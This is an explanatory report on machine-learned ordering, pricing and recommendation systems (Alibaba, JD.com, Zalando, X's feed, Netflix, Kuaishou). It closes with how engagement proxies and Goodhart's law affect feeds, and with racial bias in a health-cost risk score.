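Xie and colleagues report three results from live use. In July 2024, Alibaba tried the policy on 10% of its imported products. Compared with the change in the other 90%, stockouts fell by 0.83% and the average time goods spent in stock fell by 9.53 days. However, Xie and colleagues say these products were "cherry-picked to be problematic". A product can look problematic because it has just had a bad month, rather than because of a lasting fault in how the company orders it, and such products tend to recover without any help. The comparison removes changes that affected all imported products, such as a seasonal rise in demand, but it doesn't remove this recovery, so the pilot probably overstates the policy's effect on an average product.

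In April 2025, the policy took over all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left few products for comparison, so Alibaba simulated what the old policies would have done that month. The new policy held imported goods for one day less and domestic goods for two days less, with no clear difference in stockouts. The reduction was 4.04 days for the best-selling domestic products and 0.64 days for the slowest sellers. These results cover a much broader range of products, but because they compare real outcomes with simulated ones, any systematic error in the simulator would look like an effect of the policy.

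A 9.5-day gain on a tenth of the products would average about one day across the whole range, even if no other product improved. The April result is therefore consistent with a real and lasting gain among the pilot products. It is also consistent with a small gain across all products, with most of the pilot's improvement due to recovery.

In July and August 2025, imported goods spent 20% less time in stock than in the same months of 2024. Alibaba chose these months because they had no major promotions, but the researchers acknowledge they did not rigorously control for other changes between the two years. The comparison mainly suggests that performance stayed steady through retraining.

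Alibaba estimates that the policy saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs by cutting 350 million yuan from stock worth 5 billion. Amazon's randomised trials are stronger evidence that learned ordering works, but Alibaba has shown that a company can run one such policy across its whole product range.

### Keeping the forecast visible

JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, must decide each day how much stock to move from eight regional warehouses to smaller front warehouses near customers. Conventional optimisation took hours, and by then new orders had changed the stock levels. JD.com had earlier trained a neural network to copy the stock orders that would have been best in hindsight, but it did poorly when demand fluctuated and did not suit a system with two levels of warehouses.

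*JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system between forecast-then-optimise and fully direct learning. One part forecasts demand, another sets target stock, and a third simulates the warehouses. Training adjusts all three together to reduce a weighted sum of simulated costs, forecast errors and shortfalls in safety stock. Staff can still see the forecast, so when a target looks wrong they can check whether the forecast caused it, which they couldn't do with a network that outputs only an order.

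In tests on JD.com's data, the system raised the share of demand that front warehouses could meet by 1.05%. A companion method for choosing which products each front warehouse should carry raised the share of orders filled locally by 0.54%. A front warehouse can fill an order only if it has every item the customer ordered, so stocking the most popular products isn't always best. Shen and colleagues also say that the live system reduced costs.

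### Choosing a discount

Amazon's ordering simulator chooses stock levels for given prices. During sales events, Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, instead chooses discounts for the stock it already has. These events cover about 35% of the year and last 6.2 days on average. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) describes Zalando's pricing system, which replaced a mixture of slower algorithms, manual analysis and rules of thumb.

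For each product and country, a LightGBM model forecasts daily sales at every possible discount. The system adds up the days of the event and caps the total at the available stock. It then calculates revenue after returns and value-added tax, and subtracts delivery and return costs to get the profit from the event. Unsold and returned items also have value, because Zalando can sell them later. The system multiplies their number by the average profit per item that a separate model expects over the following months. Profit from the event plus this future profit makes up long-term profit (LTP). The system picks the discount *d* with the highest value of

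$$\text{LTP}(d) + \alpha \times \text{revenue}(d)$$

The weight *α* determines how much long-term profit Zalando will give up for more revenue now. In an invented example that ignores tax and returns, a pair of shoes is priced at €100, 100 pairs are in stock, delivery costs €10 per pair, and each unsold pair is expected to bring in €50 of profit later.

| Discount | Pairs sold | Revenue | Long-term profit | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 0.2 | Score with α = 2 |
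|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | €1,800 | €5,600 | **5,600** | 5,960 | 9,200 |
| 30% | 45 | €3,150 | €5,450 | 5,450 | **6,080** | 11,750 |
| 50% | 80 | €4,000 | €4,200 | 4,200 | 5,000 | **12,200** |

The forecasts are the same in every column, but the best discount rises from 10% to 30% to 50% as the weight increases. Managers choose the weight after the system calculates a full set of discounts for each of several weights and shows the predicted revenue, profit and average discount for each set. Revenue is partly a proxy, because Zalando also uses it to stand for attracting and keeping customers, which the system doesn't model directly.

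Zalando ran 23 A/B tests in 12 countries during 2023 and 2024, covering 6.2 million articles. It randomised articles rather than customers, so that everyone saw the same price for the same item. The new system set discounts for half of the articles, and the older, partly manual process set them for the other half. Profit was 6.00% higher with the new system (95% confidence interval 0.79% to 11.03%). Revenue was 2.23% higher and sales after returns were 0.56% higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

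The new system probably raised profit during the events, though the interval includes gains of under 1%. The gain in Germany was 16.7%, but the best results among a dozen countries are likely to be partly luck. The tests lasted 4 to 10 days, too short to show whether the unsold goods later earned what the system had assumed. Shoppers may also have switched from an article in one group to a similar one in the other, which would distort the comparison between the groups. Birr and colleagues tried to limit this by assigning similar products to the same group. The system still prices each article as though its discount did not affect sales of any other.

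### Why price forecasts need causal estimates

A pricing system needs a causal estimate of how much sales would change if only the price changed. Past sales can overstate this effect, as in the earlier example of soft drinks discounted before a hot weekend.

Past sales can also understate how much discounts increase demand. Outside sales events, Zalando discounts products that sell less than expected, so its records contain many deep discounts alongside weak sales. A model trained on these records could wrongly conclude that discounts have little effect.

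In the shoe example, suppose a 30% discount would sell 30 pairs instead of the predicted 45. With *α* at 0.2, the 30% discount would score 5,720 instead of 6,080, so the 10% discount would have been better. The system would have chosen the wrong price even though its forecast for the 10% discount was perfect.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such errors. Zalando compares each forecast with actual sales at the discount it chose, and has no record of what sales would have been at other discounts. The company also prevents the model from predicting lower sales at a higher discount, but the predicted effect of the discount can still be too large or too small.

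Choosing the highest score makes the problem worse, because a discount is more likely to be chosen if the model has overestimated its sales. Birr and colleagues showed this in a simulation where they knew the true demand at every discount. They trained two models with different loss functions, and the models' sales errors differed by only 1.8%. The first model's predicted revenue was 107% of what perfect forecasts would have produced, but the actual revenue from its prices was 89%. For the second model, the figures were 92% and 91%. Long-term profit was almost identical, so the first model's prices were not much worse, but its revenue predictions would have misled managers choosing between options. Overestimates are more dangerous when the company buys at the predicted price, as Zillow Offers did with houses.

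The most direct remedy is to vary some prices at random and measure the difference in sales. Another is double machine learning, which first predicts both the discount and the sales from other information, such as season and past demand. It then estimates the price effect from the differences between the predicted and actual values. Zalando researchers have tried this on simulated and real sales data, but the method can't correct for influences missing from the records. An estimate from past data also doesn't show how competitors or their pricing algorithms might respond to the new price.

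### What people still decide

People still have to decide how much one outcome is worth compared with another, as with Alibaba's exchange rate between stockouts and holding time. They also have to set the value of goods left over when a simulation ends. The policy learns to order cautiously if those goods are worth nothing, and to order more if it can sell them back at a high price.

Mistakes in these values can be harder to fix in a learned policy than in the newsvendor rule. With the rule, correcting the leftover cost from 0.2 back to 2 brings the next order down to 113 units. If a policy was trained with the wrong value in its objective, the company has to retrain it or switch to another one, because the effect is spread across the network's parameters. At Alibaba, staff enter service and stock goals, and the software automatically converts them to training weights, so a mistaken entry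 could affect every product after the next retraining.

People also have to step in when conditions change in ways the data don't cover. Zalando designed its system to support managers rather than replace them, and Birr and colleagues cite the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of when manual changes are necessary. The system now makes most of Zalando's algorithmic pricing decisions for sales events. Managers can reject its proposals, but the revenue and profit figures they use to judge the proposals come from the same forecasts that produced the prices.

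## How a personalised feed is put together

Ordering and pricing systems choose one number for each product, whereas a feed system picks a few dozen items out of millions for one person, ranks them, and repeats this at each visit. The best public example is the "For You" feed of X, formerly Twitter. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code. X (2026) keeps the code and a written description in its official xai-org repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It released the code on 20 January 2026, updated it on 15 May, and on 13 August added the weights that determine the ranking.

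### From millions of posts to 35

When a user opens the feed, the system looks up which posts they recently liked, answered or shared, and which accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from followed accounts, and another called Phoenix searches posts from the whole platform.

Phoenix uses two neural networks for this search. One turns the user's data and history into an embedding, and the other turns each post into an embedding. The system multiplies the user's embedding by each post's embedding, number by number, and adds up the results, as in the earlier example of the shopper and the blouse. It keeps the posts with the highest totals. The post network takes no information about the user, so the system can calculate the post embeddings in advance. When a request arrives, the system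 only has to calculate the user's embedding and run the search, which takes very little computation per post.

The retrieval stage cuts the pool to a few thousand candidates. The ranking stage then orders them with a model that needs more computing and processes the user's history together with each candidate. Using two stages saves a lot of computing, but a post that retrieval misses can't appear in the feed, however highly the ranking model would have scored it.

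Ten filters run between the two stages. They remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts with words the user has muted. These are hard limits, so the filters remove a post with a muted word whatever the model would have predicted.

The ranking model is a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model that the AI company xAI released. For each remaining post, it predicts how likely the user is to take actions such as liking it, replying, reposting it, following or muting its author, or reporting it. X's description lists 15 of these engagement signals. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, counts about 60 predictions, including how many seconds the user will spend on the post.

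The system combines the predictions into one score per post, makes some adjustments, and keeps the top 50. It then checks these for deleted posts, spam and violent content, and keeps only one post from each conversation. According to JOPR, the user gets 35 posts, and the other 15 are there to replace any that fail the checks.

### How predictions become one score

The score is a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities:

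$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \times P(\text{action}_i)$$

Actions that X wants to encourage have positive weights, and actions such as blocking or reporting have negative ones. In an invented example with only three actions, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50.

| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.025 = **0.175** |
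| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.04 + 0.50 − 0.20 = **0.34** |

Post B ranks higher, although this user is less likely to like it and eight times as likely to report it. If the company lowers the reply weight to 2, post A scores 0.095 and post B scores −0.06, so post A ranks higher. The order switches at a reply weight of 5.875. The model's predictions stay the same, so the change in order comes entirely from how much the company values a reply.

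The order also depends on calibration, because an error can affect the probabilities for one action but not the others. If the model doubled only the report probabilities, post A would score 0.15 and post B 0.14, and the order would again reverse. Reports are rare, so the model has few examples to learn these probabilities from.

### The weights X has published

JOPR lists the August weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, also reports that copying a link counts 40 times as much as a like. Social Media Today puts a repost at around 1. Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the August weight for "not interested" was −43.2.

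Each weight is multiplied by the probability of its action, so a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score. Because the weights differ so much, the last column compares them by showing how likely each other action must be to change the score by the same amount.

| Action | Weight in August 2026 | Probability that moves the score by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% |
| Repost | about 1 | about 5% |
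| Reply | 5 | 1% |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.25% |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.12% |
| Report | −234 | 0.02% |

As JOPR explains, the formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will take each action, not counts of past likes or reports. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, makes a similar mistake by multiplying invented weights by 10,000 likes and 100 blocks. Rare actions have tiny probabilities, so they need large weights to affect the score.

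Platforms change such weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed after Twitter published an earlier formula in 2023. Mick reports that by early December 2026 the weight for "not interested" had moved in four steps from −43.2 to −55.72, and describes the latest step as a heavier penalty. But the like weight had also risen since August, from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of the sums, and the "not interested" weight fell from about 86 times the size of the like weight to about 79 times.

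X also changes the models behind the probabilities. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a retrieval model trained to find posts people read to the end. X didn't disclose how much influence the new models have. Viewing time is a proxy target, and the next section covers the harm such targets can do.

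### Adjustments after the sum

X's ranking model blocks attention between candidate posts so that a post's score doesn't depend on which others are in the same batch. Its scores therefore can't reflect that the feed already contains three posts on the same subject, and later steps have to deal with repetition.

One of these steps reduces the scores of further posts by the same author. In the August code, an author's best post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula

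$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{k}$$

where *k* is the number of higher-ranked posts by the same author. The multiplier never falls below 25%, so a very good fifth post can still appear.

The system multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and does the same for replies and reposts from followed accounts. It first moves negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, without changing their order, because multiplying a negative score by 0.75 would raise it. For example, −0.06 would become −0.045.

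Another step can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around position 15 or 16. This gives the platform some data on posts it would otherwise rarely show, which matters for exposure bias (discussed in a later section). A final reshuffle favours posts that differ from one another.

The final checks are stricter for posts by authors the user doesn't follow. JOPR counts 26 checks that apply only to these posts. Some use spam detectors that catch as much spam as possible but also flag many harmless posts. X accepts these mistakes only when the user doesn't follow the author, so a post can reach the author's followers and no one else. The software that inserts advertisements may then move posts again to keep the advertisements away from sensitive content.

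### What X has left out

In January, X withheld the weights for "security reasons", according to Dataconomy, although Twitter had published them in 2023. The code also contained no information about the training data. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the code was a "redacted" version of the algorithm.

The May update added a small demonstration model with two transformer layers that people can run themselves, but still lacked the weights. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the feed-assembling code referred to more than 60 named settings, including the weights for likes and reports, in a file that X had not released.

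The August release supplied the weights and much of the filtering code. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to that release, lists what X still withholds, including the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the live search indexes, the advertising auction, the way the system builds a user's history, and several cut-off values that X replaced with 9.99. An outsider can therefore work out how given probabilities turn into a ranking, but not what probabilities the live model would assign to a given post and user.

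Published code also doesn't prove that X runs the same code. In July, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised to release the entire codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to compare it with the live system. Mick describes a case where such a check would help. X labels posts that push people to reply, and according to its documentation, predicted replies don't count towards those posts' ranking. The last switch needed to apply this rule isn't in the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on.

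### Reading a history as a sequence

X says it has removed every hand-built feature from the system. These features are inputs that engineers define, such as how often a user clicked on an author's posts last week. Older ranking models combined many of them with huge tables of embeddings, one for each user and item. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya of Netflix, 2026) cites engineering work towards models of 100 terabytes, which need special software to move their tables through memory.

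A generative recommender treats a user's history as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words, and learns to predict what comes next. The sequence keeps information that would be lost in a count. For example, watching three cookery videos in one morning suggests something different from watching three over a year, but a yearly count is the same for both.

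X's claim is more accurate for the inputs of its ranking model than for the feed as a whole. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the May code sums 22 weighted actions, using weights that engineers had tuned. People also wrote the rules that apply discounts for repeated authors and unfamiliar accounts. X's models still look up stored embeddings in embedding tables.

Some generative recommenders also choose items directly, by generating a code for each one. Kuaishou gives each video a code of three numbers, each between 1 and 8,192, so that similar videos tend to have similar codes. The model predicts the code one number at a time, keeping several promising partial codes as it goes. This could merge retrieval and ranking into one step. *GEMs* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, OneRec, as an attempt to replace the whole chain of stages with a single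 model.

### What larger models gain

Language models have improved fairly predictably as developers made them larger. Xu and colleagues credit HSTU, a generative recommender from Meta, with showing a similar pattern for recommendation as training computation increased. To test whether every recommendation task benefits equally, they trained Netflix models whose backbone, the part that processes the sequence, ranged from 2 million to 1 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings and the output layer. They kept everything else the same, including the data and the test period.

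Their measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the title a person went on to watch was at the top of the model's list, 0.5 if it was second, 0.25 if it was fourth, and so on, averaged over all cases. For each type of task, they fitted the curve

$$P(N) = P_0 - \left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-a}$$

Here *N* is the number of backbone parameters, *P₀* is the ceiling that performance approaches, and *N₀* and *a* describe how quickly the gap to that ceiling closes. If *a* were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in *N* would remove about a fifth of the remaining gap.

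| Type of task | Fitted ceiling | Gain of the new system in the live-traffic test | Loss when the output is 48 hours old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term taste | 0.311 | 22.5% | at most 4% |
| Short-term viewing | 0.604 | 11.3% | 41% |
| Viewing that depends on timing or availability | 1.075 | 7.4% | 18% |

The largest models were already close to the ceiling for short-term viewing, so making them bigger would probably help little. Long-term taste is harder to predict, but the curve suggests larger models would keep getting better at it. The ceiling of 1.075 is impossible because the measure can't exceed 1. Xu and colleagues put this down to estimation error, and it is a reason not to extend any of the three curves far beyond the model sizes they tested.

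The gains in the table come from a separate test on one week of requests from 1 million users. The 1-billion-parameter system ran alongside the live one without affecting what people saw, and Netflix compared its predictions with what they then watched. The baseline had only 2 million backbone parameters. The new system also differed in its training target, its handling of unfamiliar titles and its output layer, which needed less computation, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from size. Xu and colleagues also report positive results from several A/B tests, but give no figures.

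The biggest improvement, 28.1%, was on titles outside the model's vocabulary. A new title has no viewing history, so the model can't learn an embedding for it. The demand forecasters that relied on item names had the same weakness with products missing from their training data. Netflix addressed this by adding information about each title's content and randomly hiding the learned embeddings of some familiar titles during training, so that the model had to score those titles from the content information alone.

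### Longer histories at Kuaishou

Kuaishou's researchers tried to extend the history instead, with GEMs. The app's users average 14,500 recorded interactions, and some have over 100,000. Processing all of them for each request would take far too long, so GEMs splits each user's history into three parts. It processes the latest 256 interactions in full, picks out the most relevant of the next few thousand, and compresses everything older in advance.

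At first, the model learned how much weight to give each part, but it put most of the weight on the latest interactions and made little use of the rest. Simply adding the three parts together worked better. In an offline test, this version included the right video among its top 1,000 candidates in 38% of cases, compared with 35% for the version with learned weights and 27% for a version that had only recent interactions.

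Zhou and colleagues then ran a seven-day A/B test with 5% of users in each group. Total time in the app rose by 0.13% on Kuaishou (95% confidence interval 0.07% to 0.19%) and by 0.17% on Kuaishou Lite (0.06% to 0.27%). Video watch time rose by 0.20% and 0.35%, respectively. The control group already had a generative recommender, limited to the latest 256 interactions, so the test measured the value of a longer history, not of generative recommendation itself.

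These effects are small next to the offline results, where GEMs found 10% to 21% more of the right videos than the best competing method. The comparison is loose because the offline competitors were different systems. Still, a recommender can get much better at predicting the next video without people watching much more. Zhou and colleagues present the extra viewing time as an improvement in user experience, but the test didn't measure user experience.

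### What speed costs

Feed systems have a fraction of a second to respond. At Kuaishou, fully processing the middle stretch of a user's history took 104 milliseconds, and selecting the relevant interactions first cut this to 32. Accuracy did not fall in this case, and recall rose slightly, from 0.346 to 0.351.

Caching, which means storing a result and reusing it, has a clearer drawback. According to JOPR, X stores up to 750 scored posts for each user for 180 seconds. If at least 500 are still available when the user refreshes the feed, the system skips retrieval and the ranking model. If a user mutes a subject or starts following a new one, the scores may therefore take up to three minutes to reflect the change. X can reuse scores because the model calculates each post's score independently of the other candidates.

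Netflix measured how performance changes when stored results get much older. For short-term viewing, performance fell by 31% after 24 hours and by 41% after 48, because people had often already watched the title that the model expected them to watch next. For long-term taste, the change was at most 4%. Xu and colleagues responded by training the model on several future titles instead of only the next one. A title watched an hour later counts half as much as one watched immediately, and one watched two hours later counts a quarter as much.

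With results stored for 48 hours, this training improved performance by 22% to 28% across the three types of task. When the model responded to each request immediately, the training still helped with long-term taste but made performance on the other two worse. A training target that suits stored results can therefore be wrong for a live system. Recommendations could get worse if engineers changed how long results are cached without retraining the model.

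The system also runs too fast for people to check each score. With 2,000 candidates and 60 predictions for each, a single request produces 120,000 numbers, most of them for posts the user never sees. An engineer can list one post's predictions and recalculate the sum, but can't easily find out why the model predicted a 5% chance of a reply rather than 1%, because that figure depends on all of the network's parameters. One critic quoted by Dataconomy argued that the move to neural networks has left even the engineers who work on these systems unable to understand them.

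## When the target is only a stand-in for what people want

A feed system ranks posts by predicted likes, replies and watch time because it can't directly observe whether people are glad they saw a post. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that social media companies want to keep users entertained, but that this goal is too broad to determine which post to show a person at a given moment. The companies therefore need a target that a model can predict for each post.

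Platforms use several stand-ins at once. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected public evidence and the views of 18 experts, most of them from seven large platforms. A company's overall goal may be the number of people who open the app each day. It usually decides whether to release a change by testing it for one or two weeks and looking at measures such as clicks. The ranking score uses predicted clicks. A change can raise clicks without bringing more people back, and even people who open the app every day may wish they used it less.

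### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The more general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen in a recommender even if nobody tries to cheat, because the system picks the items with the highest scores. The eight videos below are invented.

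| Video | Chance of a click | Viewers' rating afterwards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Stunt with a misleading title | 20% | 3 |
| Celebrity quarrel | 16% | 4 |
| Comedy sketch | 12% | 8 |
| Recipe | 10% | 9 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 8% | 9 |
| Blurred concert clip | 4% | 3 |
| Copy of an old video | 2% | 2 |
| Upload with no sound | 1% | 1 |

Clicks are a fair guide to satisfaction here, with a correlation of 0.28. The average satisfaction rating of all eight videos is 4.9, and keeping the five with the most clicks raises it to 6.6. But keeping only the top two lowers it to 3.5, because a misleading title can push a video to the top more easily than good content can. Feeds are much more selective, and X picks 35 posts from a few thousand candidates.

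The same effect can be written as a formula. Let *V* be an item's value to the viewer and *U* everything else that affects the measure, such as a misleading title, so that the measure is *M = V + U*. Count all three from their averages and assume that *V* and *U* follow bell curves. The average value of the items with a given score is then

$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_U^2 + 2c} \times M$$

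where *σ²* is the variance (how widely each quantity varies) and *c* is the covariance, which is negative if items with a high *U* tend to have a low *V*. If the two variances are equal and *c* is zero, the fraction is one half. An item that scores 2 points above average is then worth 1 point above average, and an item that scores 6 is worth 3. Choosing higher scores still helps, but the score overstates the benefit by more and more.

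If *c* is below −*σ_V²*, the fraction is negative, and choosing higher scores makes the selection worse. For example, if *V* has a variance of 1, *U* has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.2, the fraction is −0.2/2.6, or about −0.08. Many of the workshop's participants said they had found negative relationships between engagement and quality large enough to be a serious problem in ranking. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

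### The case for engagement

Engagement data are plentiful and arrive within seconds. Surveys reach only a small fraction of users, and Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A model can learn the tastes of hundreds of millions of people from clicks and watch time long before it has enough survey answers.

Ranking by predicted engagement also keeps people on the platform. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for years, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Time spent is a weak sign of satisfaction, but the chronological feeds also raised the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked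 feeds also used quality scores, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

Clicks give some evidence of what people say they want. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) analyzes six months of records from a mobile news app with 1,583 user profiles. The topics people chose in their profiles matched the topics they clicked on more often than expected by chance, but covered only part of what they read most. Clicks are also a poor record of how people respond to recommendations, because many came through headlines, category pages and other routes. Of the clicks Park could compare, 11.29% were on articles in that day's recommendation list, against 9.13% for a chance-based baseline.

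Workshop participants generally found that actions requiring time or effort, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, were a better sign than a quick like that someone would keep using the platform. YouTube and Facebook both shifted their targets toward such actions.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watching time to surveys

A click on a video records a choice made before the video starts, so a recommender that aims for clicks rewards tempting titles and thumbnails. In 2012, YouTube changed its target from clicks to a combination of clicks and watch time. By the company's own account, in a 2021 post by executive Cristos Goodrow (cited by Cunningham and colleagues), clicks fell at first, but more people kept using the site in the long run.

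Watch time is a better measure than clicks of what people want, but it is still a stand-in, and the EU has objected to its use as a signal. Someone who gives up on a 20-minute repair video after 8 minutes adds more watch time than someone who finds the answer in a 3-minute video. YouTube therefore also asks some viewers what they thought of a video. Most people never answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict what every viewer would say. A 2019 paper describes how the ranking system uses these predictions.

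The wording of such a survey matters a lot. Several platforms found that people rarely choose below 4 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey therefore offered one negative answer and four positive ones, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", to distinguish decent videos from excellent ones.

YouTube also began to rank tabloid-style and "trashy" videos lower. Three weeks later, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. A two-week test judged only on watch time would probably have led YouTube to reject the change.

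### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) to favour exchanges between people over passive viewing. Predicted comments and shares became important to a post's rank. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who noticed that replies were the most important signal in Twitter's published weights and called this "very similar to MSI".

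Writing a comment takes more effort than pressing a like button, so a comment seems to be a better sign that a post mattered to someone. But people also comment to argue, and a model that predicts comments doesn't distinguish a friendly conversation from an argument unless engineers add a separate signal.

Facebook compared users whose feeds were ranked with MSI against a holdout group. In 2018, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with MSI. Other surveys asked users whether their feed was relevant and whether it showed people who were important to them, and the differences were undetectable or barely detectable. These gains are very small for a change to the target of the whole feed.

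Other leaked internal research found problems with engagement itself. A 2019 analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's own scale. In 2020, the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, got fewer good ratings and more bad ratings than average. This is the pattern in the table of invented videos, where the measure fails among the highest-scoring items.

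Facebook responded by changing the formula for political posts, where the problem seemed worst. In 2021, it stopped using predicted comments or shares to raise these posts in the feed. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they rank political and health posts differently.

### What Twitter showed people and what they said they wanted

Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. They have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because people's answers may not match what they later do. A ranking system that learns from engagement relies on revealed preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far revealed and stated preferences differ on Twitter.

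In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first 10 posts that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person. They also collected the 10 latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in mixed order and said what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

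The table shows the average difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

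The ranked feed also contained more partisan posts and more hostility towards political opponents (both +0.24). Since both feeds reflected the accounts people had chosen to follow, those choices alone can't explain the difference. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranked feed therefore succeeded by the company's measure while showing people political posts they wanted less than those they would have seen in time order. For posts in general, people slightly preferred the ranked feed.

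Milli and colleagues then tried an alternative feed, made up of the 10 posts each participant most wanted to see out of their full set of about 20. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by people on the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore show them fewer opposing views. A modified version, which used hostility to break ties between equally wanted posts, largely avoided this.

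The study has several limitations. Participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The alternative feed could choose from only about 20 posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A platform choosing from millions of posts might find civil ones from the other political side that people would welcome. The study also measured each person's feed only at particular moments, so it can't show how a different ranking would change what people post.

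People's clicks can conflict with what they say they want, and comparing the two doesn't show which preference is the real one. Someone might click on every story about a celebrity divorce but say they don't want to see any more. They may regret the clicks, or they may enjoy the stories and be embarrassed to admit it. A platform that relies only on clicks may keep showing them stories they regret opening, while one that relies only on their answers may remove stories they enjoy.

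### Why replies may be a poor signal

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with the personal values of 715 American users. The 19 values included tradition, caring for others and personal security. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers calculated which values made X more likely to promote a post.

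People's own values correlated positively (0.30) with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but negatively (−0.15) with the values that X's ranking promoted. This second correlation was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a small positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats.

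Replies may explain part of it. Posts that people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to posts they disagree with. According to Epstein and colleagues, Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. In X's August 2026 weights, the ratio was still 10 to 1.

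This explanation is plausible but unproven. The analysis of personal engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues didn't change the weight on replies to see whether the feed would improve, and they say future research needs to test the cause directly.

### When cost stands in for illness

A poor target can do more serious harm when a prediction decides who gets medical help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems use to find patients for programmes offering extra care. SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias* reports that the software covers 70 million patients a year.

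The software gives each patient a risk score by predicting their future health costs. It automatically identifies patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and flags those between the 55th and 96th for a doctor to consider, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Predicting costs seems a reasonable choice because sicker people generally cost more to treat and health systems already have cost data for their patients.

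But Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so their care cost less. Among patients who scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

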